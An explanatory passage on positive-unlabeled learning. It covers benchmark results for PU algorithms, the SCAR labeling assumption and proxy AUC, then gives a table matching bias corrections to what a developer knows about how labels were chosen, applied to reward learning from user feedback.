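Wang and colleagues' benchmark compares 17 PU algorithms on four datasets. No algorithm was best in every case, and some early, simple ones did well. Matching the algorithm to how the data were collected often mattered more than using a newer one. On one version of CIFAR-10, adjusting the 2015 unbiased PU risk method for one-sample data raised its score from 80.2 to 85.9 percent, compared with 87.1 percent for the best algorithm. On a harder version, the same adjustment raised its score from 66.2 to 77.2 percent, compared with 79.1 percent for the best algorithm.

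In the benchmark, a method's performance can also depend heavily on having a validation set with true negatives. Holistic-PU reached 81.8 percent on the easier version when its settings were chosen with such a set, but 50.2 percent, no better than guessing, when they were chosen by proxy accuracy. LBE fell only from 85.0 to 82.7 percent. On the harder version, the top algorithm differed across three ways of choosing settings, with two algorithms tied for first under one of them.

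Another criterion in the benchmark, proxy AUC, measures how often a labeled positive outranks an unlabeled example. It doesn't require the class prior, but it still relies on SCAR. In the length example, a model that ranks all long responses first has a proxy AUC of 0.70 and a true AUC of 0.40, which is worse than chance.

The benchmark labels positives with a constant probability, so its rankings may not carry over to biased data. Recent work often makes the same assumption, known as SCAR (selected completely at random). For example, *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) pretrains a model to handle new positive-unlabeled datasets without further training, but all its pretraining datasets follow SCAR.

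### Matching the correction to what the developer knows

The right correction depends on what the developer knows about how people chose the labeled examples.

| What the developer knows | Suitable correction | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The propensity of each group, for example from an audit | Propensity weighting | Noise in groups with few labels |
| The ratios between propensities, and the class prior | Normalized weights | A wrong class prior distorts the scale |
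| Which features affect the propensity, but not how strongly | SAR-EM | The data may still fit several answers |
| People label the clearest successes most often | The naive ranking, with a separately chosen threshold | The scores are not probabilities |
| Bad behavior looks the same as in an earlier, representatively labeled collection | The two-step method from *Arbitrary Positive Shift* | It accepts new kinds of bad behavior |
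| Every good behavior is equally likely to get a label | Non-negative PU learning or simple rescaling | Hidden bias, if the belief is wrong |

Xu and Denil's positive-unlabeled reward learning belongs in the last row, although demonstrations seldom justify the belief. ImplicitRM doesn't fit neatly into any row, because it uses no outside knowledge of the selection. A developer could add such knowledge by limiting the action network's inputs to features that affect users' readiness to react, such as the type of conversation or the position of the copy button. This change would make ImplicitRM more like SAR-EM.

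A developer with none of this knowledge can run several corrections and check whether they rank the behaviors in the same order. If they don't, the developer can't tell which one is right from how well each fits the labels. Judging a few hundred behaviors from the groups where the corrections differ would be more useful than trying another algorithm. Even if the corrections agree, they may share a mistake, as the naive model and the standard correction do in the length example.
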